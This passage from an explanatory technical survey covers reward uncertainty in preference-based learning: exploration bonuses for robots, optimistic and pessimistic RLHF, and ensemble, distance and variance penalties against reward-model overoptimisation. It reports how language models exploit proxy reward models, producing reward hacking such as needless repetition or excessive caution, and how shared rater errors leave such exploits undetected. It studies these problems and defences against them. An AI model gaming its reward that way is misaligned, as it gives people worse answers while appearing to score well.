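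| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

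With the larger budgets, the bonus also helped or made no difference in every task, but the individual differences are weak evidence. Five runs give 0.80 ± 0.40 when four succeed completely and one fails completely, so the whole difference in the door-closing task may come from one run. Liang and colleagues also tried three decay rates for the bonus and reported the best, an advantage that plain PEBBLE didn't have.

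Two other results support the explanation. Bonuses for novel states or hard-to-predict outcomes, tuned similarly, also sped up learning, but by less than the bonus for reward uncertainty. On the door-opening task, RUNE learned a reward closer to the true one, as we would expect if the bonus leads to more informative comparisons.

With a small budget, the comparisons stop partway through training. After that, no new data corrects the reward models, and only the decaying weight keeps the robot from seeking out situations where the models still disagree.

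### Using uncertainty to choose questions

An agent can also use uncertainty only to decide what to ask, and ignore it when choosing how to act. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues trained a robot this way in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*. A Gaussian process predicts an expert's rating from a few features of each attempt, and the robot improves its policy using only the mean prediction. After each round, an acquisition function selects one attempt, and the robot shows it to the expert if the standard deviation of the predicted rating is more than λ times the estimated rating noise.

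That standard deviation includes the noise, so the ratio can't fall below 1. With λ = 1.1, the robot asks when the epistemic variance is more than about a fifth of the noise variance. With λ = 3, it asks only when the epistemic variance is more than eight times the noise variance.

On a simulated five-joint arm, the choice of acquisition function had little effect on final performance but a large effect on the number of ratings used. GP-UCB used especially many. Probability of improvement used the fewest and performed slightly worse in the end. Daniel and colleagues chose it for their grasping experiment to keep the number of human ratings low.

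In that experiment, a five-fingered robot hand learned to pick up a cardboard box weighted with metal bars. It couldn't see the box and had only the forces at its fingertips as features. It learned to grasp the box in all three trials, each of 150 grasps. It asked for 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint failed, so the robot had to find a different grasp and asked for 27. With a hand-written reward for total fingertip force, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The robot then learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first trial.

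The experts were the researchers themselves, and there were only three trials. Still, the robot needed far fewer ratings than grasps (6 to 27 for 150), and it managed this without seeking out actions with uncertain rewards.

Daniel and colleagues also proposed a score called expected policy divergence. It estimates how much a rating would change the robot's next policy update, so a question scores zero if its answer would not change the policy. On the simulated arm, this score performed as well as the probability of improvement with fewer questions, and the robot stopped asking for ratings once the policy had settled. On a simulated pendulum, it needed less than half as many questions. The score is closer to the value of information than σ is, though it could still be high for a question whose answer would only move the policy between two equally good behaviours.

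Choosing questions by information gain can waste them for a similar reason. Suppose a robot's estimate of the value of moss has a standard deviation of 1, and its estimate for sand has a standard deviation of 3. A rating with a noise variance of 1 gives 0.35 nats of information about moss or 1.15 about sand (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A robot that maximises information gain would therefore ask about sand, even if the park has none.

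Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose questions by how similar the remaining reward functions are expected to become, rather than by information gain. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to make pairs of reward functions drawn from the updated posterior most alike. The designer defines "alike", for instance as ranking routes in the same order, and can measure it on behaviour from where the robot will work rather than where people answer the questions.

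The new scores beat information gain in three settings with simulated answers. One setting was synthetic. In another, a reward for feeding a patient with one robot arm was learned from questions about a different model of arm. In the third, a reward for writing quality on a philosophy forum was learned from comparisons of comments on a veterinary forum. The score designed for a particular goal wasn't always the best at it. In the forum task, a version designed for predicting answers eventually also won on a measure of how similarly rewards rank comments, which a different version was designed for.

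Like information gain, these scores are for choosing questions, not a robot's actions, because they leave out the harm of carrying out the behaviour.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

Daniel and colleagues' robot could ask only about things it had already done. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed this limit in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* with a method called ReQueST. ReQueST uses a model of how the world changes to generate behaviour that no robot has carried out, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

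The ideal question would maximise the value of information, which they define as the improvement in the agent's performance in its future environment. Computing it would involve finding the best policy for every updated reward model, so they use four simpler scores:

- the disagreement between several reward models;
- a high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the model wrongly thinks is good;
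- a low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour;
- the distance from everything already labelled.

In one experiment, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training, but in the upper right, close to the trap, during testing. Methods that collected labels only for real behaviour from training never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the failure rate was zero. Early on, the second score led to queries about points beyond the goal in the upper right, because the reward model had wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was good. The simulated user labelled these points neutral, which corrected the mistake.

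Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that real behaviour from training would not reveal the trap, and they ran it with only three random seeds. When the agent started in the same place in training and test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Much of ReQueST's advantage also came from being able to ask about any position. Asking about random positions also worked but took more questions.

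Uncertainty mattered more in some tasks than in others. In navigation, removing the disagreement score hurt performance, but removing any other single score didn't. In a car-racing game played from images, removing the search for low rewards hurt most, because ordinary driving rarely produced examples of the car leaving the road.

An imagined crash does no damage, so ReQueST can take any risk when choosing which behaviour to ask a person to judge. But it needs a good model of the world. In the racing game, the agent learned that model by acting at random, which could be dangerous outside a simulation. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or reusing one model for many tasks.

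### Optimism for language models

A language model can explore by writing an unusual answer and letting someone compare it with another. This is possible in online training, where the current model keeps writing new answers for comparison. In offline training, the comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound for an optimistic method of online training. In each round, the method fits a reward model to all comparisons so far, adds a bonus to the reward, and computes the best policy for the sum. The bonus is large when two candidate reward functions can agree closely on past comparisons but disagree on a new one. It measures uncertainty about differences in reward between answers, so an unknown constant in the reward doesn't affect it.

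The total regret grows like $\log T$, compared with roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for GP-UCB. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhao and others proved this rate in 2025 for training with a KL penalty. The new result extends it to a family of similar penalties.

The KL penalty explains the difference because it makes the policy change gradually as the estimated reward changes. An agent without the penalty always takes the option that looks best, so a small error in the reward can change its choice completely. Suppose the penalty's coefficient τ is 1 and two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model. Overestimating one answer's reward by 0.2 then adds about 0.005 to the regret, and halving the error to 0.1 reduces this to about 0.00125, a quarter as much. The regret therefore depends on the sum of the squared uncertainties, which grows like $\log T$ for a linear reward, while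 the sum of the uncertainties grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

This regret includes the penalty for leaving the starting model, so it doesn't measure the distance from the best possible answers. The bound also weakens in proportion to $1/\tau$ as the penalty shrinks. The bound assumes that a finite set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, which nobody can guarantee for people's opinions of text. Wu and colleagues add that computing the bonus in each round is demanding, and propose a second algorithm that avoids this computation by using the best policy's sensitivity to changes in the reward.

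The method of Cen and colleagues, which also avoids computing uncertainty, switches from optimism to pessimism by changing one sign. It fits the reward function $r$ by minimising

$$\ell(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)$$

where $\ell(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons, $J^*(r)$ is the value of the best policy for $r$ (including the KL penalty), and α is a positive weight. The sign $s$ is 1 (optimistic) for online training and −1 (pessimistic) for offline training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents the same recipe for both settings.

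Finding $J^*(r)$ looks as hard as training a new language model for every candidate reward. But for the best policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r(y) - \tau\log(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is the same for every answer $y$ to a prompt, and it equals the policy's value on that prompt. One can therefore average it over answers from any policy. Cen and colleagues use the calibration policy, whose average reward they fix at zero, which leaves

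$$J^*(r) = -\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}\big[\log\pi_r(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The method can then train the language model directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, with this one extra term.

The sign $s$ acts as a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a prompt has two answers that are equally likely under the starting model, and the calibration policy always gives the first. The second answer won $w$ of $n$ comparisons. With τ = 1, the trained model gives the second answer with probability $w/(n - s\alpha)$. The table uses α = 1.

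| Comparisons, half won by each answer | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50% | 50.5% |

The effect fades as comparisons accumulate, as it would for a score that used σ. With no comparisons, the optimistic version raises the second answer's reward without limit, so the model gives only that answer, which nobody has judged. Offline training would not correct this. Online training might not either if α is too large, because Cen and colleagues draw both answers in a new pair from the current model, and a model that always gives the same answer produces pairs with nothing to compare. Wu and colleagues instead draw one of the two answers from the previous round's model.

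Assuming a linear reward, Cen and colleagues prove that their method's regret matches the rates known for ordinary reinforcement learning. They also report improved performance in experiments that used optimism online and pessimism offline, including on summarising posts. In their set-up, a scoring model can make the comparisons instead of a person. If that model overrates long answers, optimistic exploration will find long answers sooner, and the feedback will reinforce the error.

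## Does penalising uncertainty stop language models from exploiting reward models?

Once developers have trained a reward model on comparisons of answers, they use it in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model by sampling answers, scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty with coefficient τ keeps the model close to its starting point.

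Both procedures can lead to reward overoptimisation, because they also find answers that the reward model overrates.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this problem using one "gold" reward model, instead of human raters, to label the comparisons. Proxy reward models were trained on those labels, and PPO or best-of-n sampling then optimised the proxy. Human raters would have had to provide an enormous number of labels, because fitting curves takes many measurements of small differences.

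As optimisation continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward rises only at first and then falls. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the change in gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats of KL divergence, and the whole gain has gone by 55 nats. Past that point, the trained model is worse than the one it started from.

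*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't use the curves to predict how far extra data would postpone the peak.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't move a model as far from its starting point as PPO can. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.9 nats for 128 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

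Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The same formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

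### Where the penalty enters

In best-of-n sampling, a cautious system returns the answer with the highest $\mu + k\sigma$, where $k$ is negative. Suppose a language model writes 100 ordinary answers with a true reward of 0 and five unusual ones with a true reward of −0.5. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary answers and 1 on unusual ones. Choosing by predicted reward alone returns an unusual answer about 58% of the time. If $\sigma$ is accurate, this falls to 17% with $k=-1$ and 2% with $k=-2$. But if the reward model gives both kinds of answer a $\sigma$ of 0.2, every answer gets the same penalty, so the rate stays at about 58% for every $k$.

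In reinforcement learning, $\mu+k\sigma$ replaces the reward, and the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mu(y)/\tau}\,e^{k\sigma(y)/\tau}$$

With $k=-1$ and τ = 0.1, an extra 0.3 of σ makes an answer about 20 times less likely. A penalty on σ is meant to be more selective than a KL penalty alone, which discourages every departure from the starting model, including those that the comparisons clearly support.

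### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold set-up with ensembles of reward models. They scored each answer by the members' mean score, their lowest score, or their mean minus a multiple of the variance, three rules that Hahami and colleagues later derived from one formula. Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU hours.

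With best-of-n, there was no overoptimisation under the two cautious rules, but using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Coste and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At every value, the cautious ensembles ended with a gold reward at least as high as a single reward model's. Caution therefore did more than compensate for a KL penalty that was too low, though the gain may have been very small at the best setting.

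Ensembles can be made to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with one model that had three linear output heads, over 15 epochs of PPO. The gold rewards were similar, but the model with three heads needed one epoch of reward training, while each full model needed three. The proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, but both came from the OPT family, so the test could fail to detect weaknesses that OPT models share.

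The main limit on ensembles is that their members can share the same weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against one reward model could fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data, so part of the apparent gain came from quirks of a single model. Ensembles reduced this problem, and worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some exploits survived because every member made the same kind of mistake.

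In that case, σ may be much smaller than the actual error. Suppose each of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9. The error of their mean then has a standard deviation of 0.96, but the spread between members is only about 0.32. The lowest member's estimate is on average only 0.37 below the mean. Adding members would give a better estimate of the 0.32 but would not bring it closer to 0.96.

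### Caution against averaging and a KL penalty

An ensemble may help simply because averaging several reward models gives a more accurate one. Results from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, help to separate this effect from that of penalising uncertainty. They compared their reward model, InfoRM, with several alternatives, and GPT-4 judged the answers of the resulting language models. The table shows InfoRM's lead over each alternative for Llama 2 7B, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. A smaller lead means the alternative did better.

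| Alternative | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 44.6 | 56.0 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 54.5 | 6.5 | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| Ensemble, mean | 33.9 | 42.5 | 22.0 | 47.5 |
| Ensemble, lowest member | 26.3 | 32.8 | 13.7 | 35.4 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 33.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 | 41.0 |

On the two safety datasets, Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, the KL penalty did far better than any ensemble. On the other two, the ensembles did better, and on Anthropic-Helpful the KL penalty did worse than no penalty. Averaging the ensemble's rewards, without penalising uncertainty, was enough to get much of the ensembles' advantage over a single model.

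The extra benefit of caution also depended on the language model. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the lowest reward from any ensemble member worked best. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the plain mean beat both cautious rules on all four datasets. These comparisons are indirect, made through a common opponent. The ensembles were also baselines for another method, so better-chosen penalty weights might have helped them. Still, averaging was a stronger baseline than a single reward model.

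### Best-of-n with a statistical lower bound

Liu and colleagues modelled differences between raters and used the resulting uncertainty to choose answers. Their reward is linear in 2,048 features from a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted it to comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The cautious rule returns the answer whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, which at 95% confidence means $k=-1.96$.

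A fine-tuned Mistral 7B generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, provided the gold scores. Liu and colleagues also tried both rules with penalties that don't use σ. The best of these was a Wasserstein penalty, which lowers the score of answers far from what the language model usually generates.

| Answers per prompt | Predicted reward | Lower bound | Predicted reward, Wasserstein penalty | Lower bound, Wasserstein penalty |
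|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

The lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, counting two further pairs of rules with penalties based on KL divergence and answer length. Its advantage in plain best-of-n sampling was between 0.7% and 2.2%, and the paper gives no error bars.

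The lower bound didn't stop overoptimisation. Between 40 and 128 answers, the gold score fell by about 50 points whether or not the rule used σ. At 128 answers, the lower bound raised the gold score by 5 points, compared with 98 for the Wasserstein penalty.

One likely reason is that this σ, like the σ in other last-layer models, leaves out uncertainty about the features. In simulations where the model's assumptions were true, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward in roughly 92% to 95% of trials, but real text may not meet those assumptions.

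*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same kind of score for best-of-n sampling, but its uncertainty estimate is meant to detect answers that differ from the typical ones on which the reward model is accurate. This makes it closer to the Wasserstein penalty.

### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and use σ in the KL penalty instead. For each answer, their version of PPO maximises

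$$\mu(y) - \sigma^2(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

so an uncertain reward has less power to move the model.

The paper gives the best policy as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mu/(\tau\sigma^2)}$. If that were right, adding a constant to every reward would change which answers the model prefers. But the derivation has to make the probabilities sum to one, and when σ varies between answers, this leaves a constant ν inside the exponent:

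$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\nu}{\tau\,\sigma^2(y)} - 1\right)$$

ν absorbs any constant added to the rewards, so the zero point doesn't matter. When σ is very large, the fraction approaches zero and the answer keeps about 37% of its starting probability, whatever its predicted reward. A penalty on σ would instead drive that probability towards zero.

In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary training on noisy rewards did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for variance-aware training. The language model experiments trained 80 policies with each method. For GPT-2, ten reward models based on Gemma 2B supplied the rewards, and a larger model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the "true" reward. The average true reward was 0.34 with variance-aware training and 0.31 with ordinary training, which is not a significant difference.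 Variance-aware training reduced the share of policies worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%.

The tests on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B provide weaker evidence about exploitation. A language model judge gave each text a range of scores to represent the views of a diverse population. Training drew a random score from this range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true score. The rewards were therefore noisy but had no systematic error for a policy to exploit. The width of the range also represents disagreement between people, not a lack of data about the reward.

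Some of these runs produced very little improvement. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, 48% of the ordinary Mistral policies scored below the starting model. If the scores are roughly normal, the average gain was about 0.02 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

A stronger KL penalty might also explain why the new method gave more consistent results. As the algorithm is written, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of σ². A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the new method would keep the model much closer to where it started. When the judge used a scale of 1 to 10, the method's advantage shrank from 4.5 times less variance between policies to 1.8 times less. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to smaller differences in σ between answers, but a weaker KL penalty would have the same effect.

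### Building caution into the reward model

A developer can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first fit an ordinary reward model, then fine-tune it against an opponent that selects high-scoring answers by best-of-n sampling. After each selection, they update the reward model to try to make its scores more pessimistic. They argue that a language model can then maximise the reward greedily, without a KL penalty.

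This is a stronger claim than Coste and colleagues made, because their cautious PPO still needed a small KL penalty. The claim depends on whether the opponent finds the same mistakes that PPO would later exploit. With 64 samples per prompt, best-of-n stays within a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the model it samples from, while PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit.

Other methods predict a distribution of rewards and use its spread during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies this to GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 3, GRPO pushes the model strongly towards the last, even if the 3 is an error. The paper's method gives uncertain rewards less influence. It uses conformal prediction, which adjusts predicted intervals until they contain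 the intended share of held-out examples.

The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking than standard GRPO on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. However, conformal intervals are guaranteed to have the right coverage only on data like the held-out examples, and training gradually moves the language model's outputs away from those examples.

Bayesian last layers can also provide a σ for the penalty, but σ has other uses. *RewardUQ* lists methods that discard uncertain samples, and Hahami and colleagues mention a system that asks a stronger language model to judge them. The stronger model can correct a mistaken reward, which a penalty can't do.

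### Pessimistic preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward to penalise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead makes DPO cautious by combining several trained models. The method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a small adapter on each part with a slightly more conservative version of DPO. It then corrects the models to a common scale and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any model assigns it.

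Suppose one member gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Without the correction, the minimums are 0.7, 0 and 0, so PEPO always returns the first answer. Averaging the members' probabilities would return a disputed answer 30% of the time.

Summing over every possible text to normalise these probabilities is infeasible, so the exact method draws answers from one member and accepts or rejects them. This takes longer when the members disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could output "I don't know" after too many rejections. For most experiments, they used a faster version that combines the members one token at a time.

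They also prove a bound on how far PEPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$. The bound depends on how well the data cover that policy, as measured by

$$C^* = \sum_x \nu(x)\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. The corresponding bound for DPO uses the worst-covered policy of all. If one possible answer makes up only a millionth of the data, the coefficient is a million, even if that answer is useless.

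The proof applies only when there are finitely many prompts and answers, with no generalisation between them. It also requires far more members than the experiments used. With 100 prompts, ten answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem sets the number of members, $L$, to 43.

In practice, PEPO needed only two or three ensemble members. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge. With DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped substantially. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off, using two members for Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B and three for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding more members made the two 7B models worse, because each member had less data. Using validation loss to decide when to stop DPO didn't select the best version.

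At their best epochs, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. The closest competitor, χ²PO, which is also pessimistic, won 70.7% and 82.8%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Comparing the best epochs leaves out the later decline, so the training curves are better evidence about overoptimisation. None of the competing methods was an ensemble, so some of PEPO's lead may come from combining models rather than from taking the minimum across them.

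PEPO has to run every member of its ensemble to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that later training could start from. It also worked on a 34-billion-parameter model, but most experiments with uncertainty penalties have used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Does σ rise on answers that exploit the reward model?

Miao and colleagues looked directly at where exploiting answers fall in a reward model's features. GPT-4 labelled the answers that showed common signs of reward hacking, such as needless repetition or excessive caution. InfoRM trains its features to keep information about preferences and discard the rest of the text. In these features, the hacked answers lay far from the answers of the starting model, for four language models and 15 datasets. The distance of an answer with features $s$ is

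$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^\top C^{-1}(s-m)}$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's features.

This distance has nearly the same form as the σ of a Bayesian last layer, $\sqrt{\phi^\top S\,\phi}$, since $S$ is also roughly an inverse covariance, though of the features in the training comparisons. Both grow in directions where the data vary little. But Miao and colleagues did not find that hacked answers stood out in the features of a standard reward model. Even an accurate posterior over the last layer of such a model may therefore miss many exploits. They measured distance and not σ, so their result strongly suggests this but does not prove it.

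Where the features do separate hacked answers, a penalty seems useful. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $D$ from the InfoRM reward and compared this with using a KL penalty on the same reward. For Llama 2, the new penalty won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 13.0% on Anthropic-Helpful, and won 30.0% and lost 24.2% on Anthropic-Harmless. Both versions used the same reward model, so this is a fairer test against a KL penalty than the comparisons with ensembles. Against InfoRM with no penalty, the new penalty won 28.2% and lost 24.2% on Anthropic-Helpful, so most of its 44-point lead over the KL penalty on that dataset reflects how much the KL penalty hurt.

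GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the winners, so these results can't reveal exploits that GPT-4 also rates highly. Experiments with gold reward models have a similar limitation, and they probably make uncertainty penalties look better than they would with human raters. In a gold experiment, the labels are correct by definition, apart from any noise the experimenters add. The proxy's errors therefore come mainly from too little data or capacity, and those are the errors that make ensemble members disagree.

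People make systematic mistakes as well. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Every reward model trained on their comparisons will learn to favour confidence, and collecting more comparisons will make σ smaller. A language model can then exploit this preference with answers that have a high predicted reward and a low σ, and no negative $k$ will discourage those answers.

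## How much weight should uncertainty get?

In several of the experiments with risk weights, the reported value was the one that worked best among those tried. Anyone deploying an agent has to choose the weight before seeing the results, and expected-utility theory gives a reason to choose zero.

### The case for zero

Expected-utility theory starts from axioms about consistent preferences and derives a rule for choosing between options. The most important axiom, independence, requires that if you prefer option f to option g, you also prefer a lottery between f and a third option h to the same lottery between g and h. Together with milder axioms, this implies that you rank options by the average of some utility function. Aversion to risk should then be part of the utilities, so if destroying two moss beds is more than twice as bad as destroying one, the utilities should reflect that. A learned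 reward that already measures how good outcomes are serves as the utility, so the agent should maximise the mean reward.

A penalty on σ violates the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. In the earlier example, route A has a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 0.1, and route B a mean of 1.2 and a σ of 0.6. At $k=-0.4$ both routes score 0.96, but a policy that mixes them scores 0.983.

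If the posterior is right, a robot that takes A gives up an average of 0.2 reward per crossing. Suppose it faces a hundred such choices in a hundred different parks, with independent errors. Always taking A then gives up an average of 20 in total, and the chance that A turns out better overall is about 1 in 2,000, so the robot protects against something that almost never happens. If all hundred crossings use the same two routes, the average loss is still 20, but the chance that A turns out better is 37%.

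### The optimiser's curse

A common argument for caution is that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

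The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
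| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1 because of an error in the simulation, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared.

A choice can be right even if its result is disappointing. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), attributes the disappointment to an overly optimistic estimate of the decision's value. If all three estimates are equally noisy and nothing else sets the options apart, picking the highest is still the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates bias in the winner's estimated value from regret, and shows that the best correction depends on which matters to the decision-maker. Regret is what matters for a planner. Subtracting 0.85 from every estimate would make its forecasts more accurate but wouldn't reduce regret, because it would still choose the same option.

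The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, and its label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice.

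Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and an estimate $V$ has noise variance $v^2$, the posterior mean for Gaussian values is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}\,(V-m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates further. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.01 shrinks to 0.99, and an estimate of 1.5 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 0.75. The ranking reverses, although the planner is not risk-averse. Shrinkage also raises a noisy estimate of −1.5 to −0.75, whereas a penalty on σ would lower it further.

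After shrinkage, the planner needs no extra correction for having chosen the option with the highest estimate. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) quotes Dawid's explanation that a posterior is already conditioned on all the data, so it is the same whether the option was chosen in advance or because it looked best. For example, if 30 options have true values drawn from the prior above and a noise variance of 1, the highest estimate averages 2.89. Shrinkage halves this to 1.44, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

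A Gaussian process automatically shrinks uncertain rewards towards the prior mean. The optimiser's curse is therefore not a reason to use a negative $k$ if the agent has the right prior and noise model.

### When the posterior is wrong

Those conditions are demanding. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their method adds an experiment-specific shrinkage factor to reduce this sensitivity.

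Suppose that in the example with 30 options, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent believes it is 1. The highest estimate is 2.28. The agent shrinks it to 1.14, when the right prior would shrink it to 0.46. If a familiar option is known to be worth 0.8, a risk-neutral agent rejects it for the unfamiliar option with the highest estimate and loses 0.34 on average. The agent's σ for the unfamiliar option is 0.71, so any $k$ below about −0.48 would have prevented the mistake.

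The cautious choice, route A, is better than route B if the model overestimates B by more than 0.2 relative to A. If the model overestimates B's mean by $e$ with probability $p$, and is otherwise right, A is the better choice when $pe > 0.2$. For an overestimate of 1, $p$ must be above 20%. If B might really be worth −6, like the protected moss, a probability of 3% is enough to favor A.

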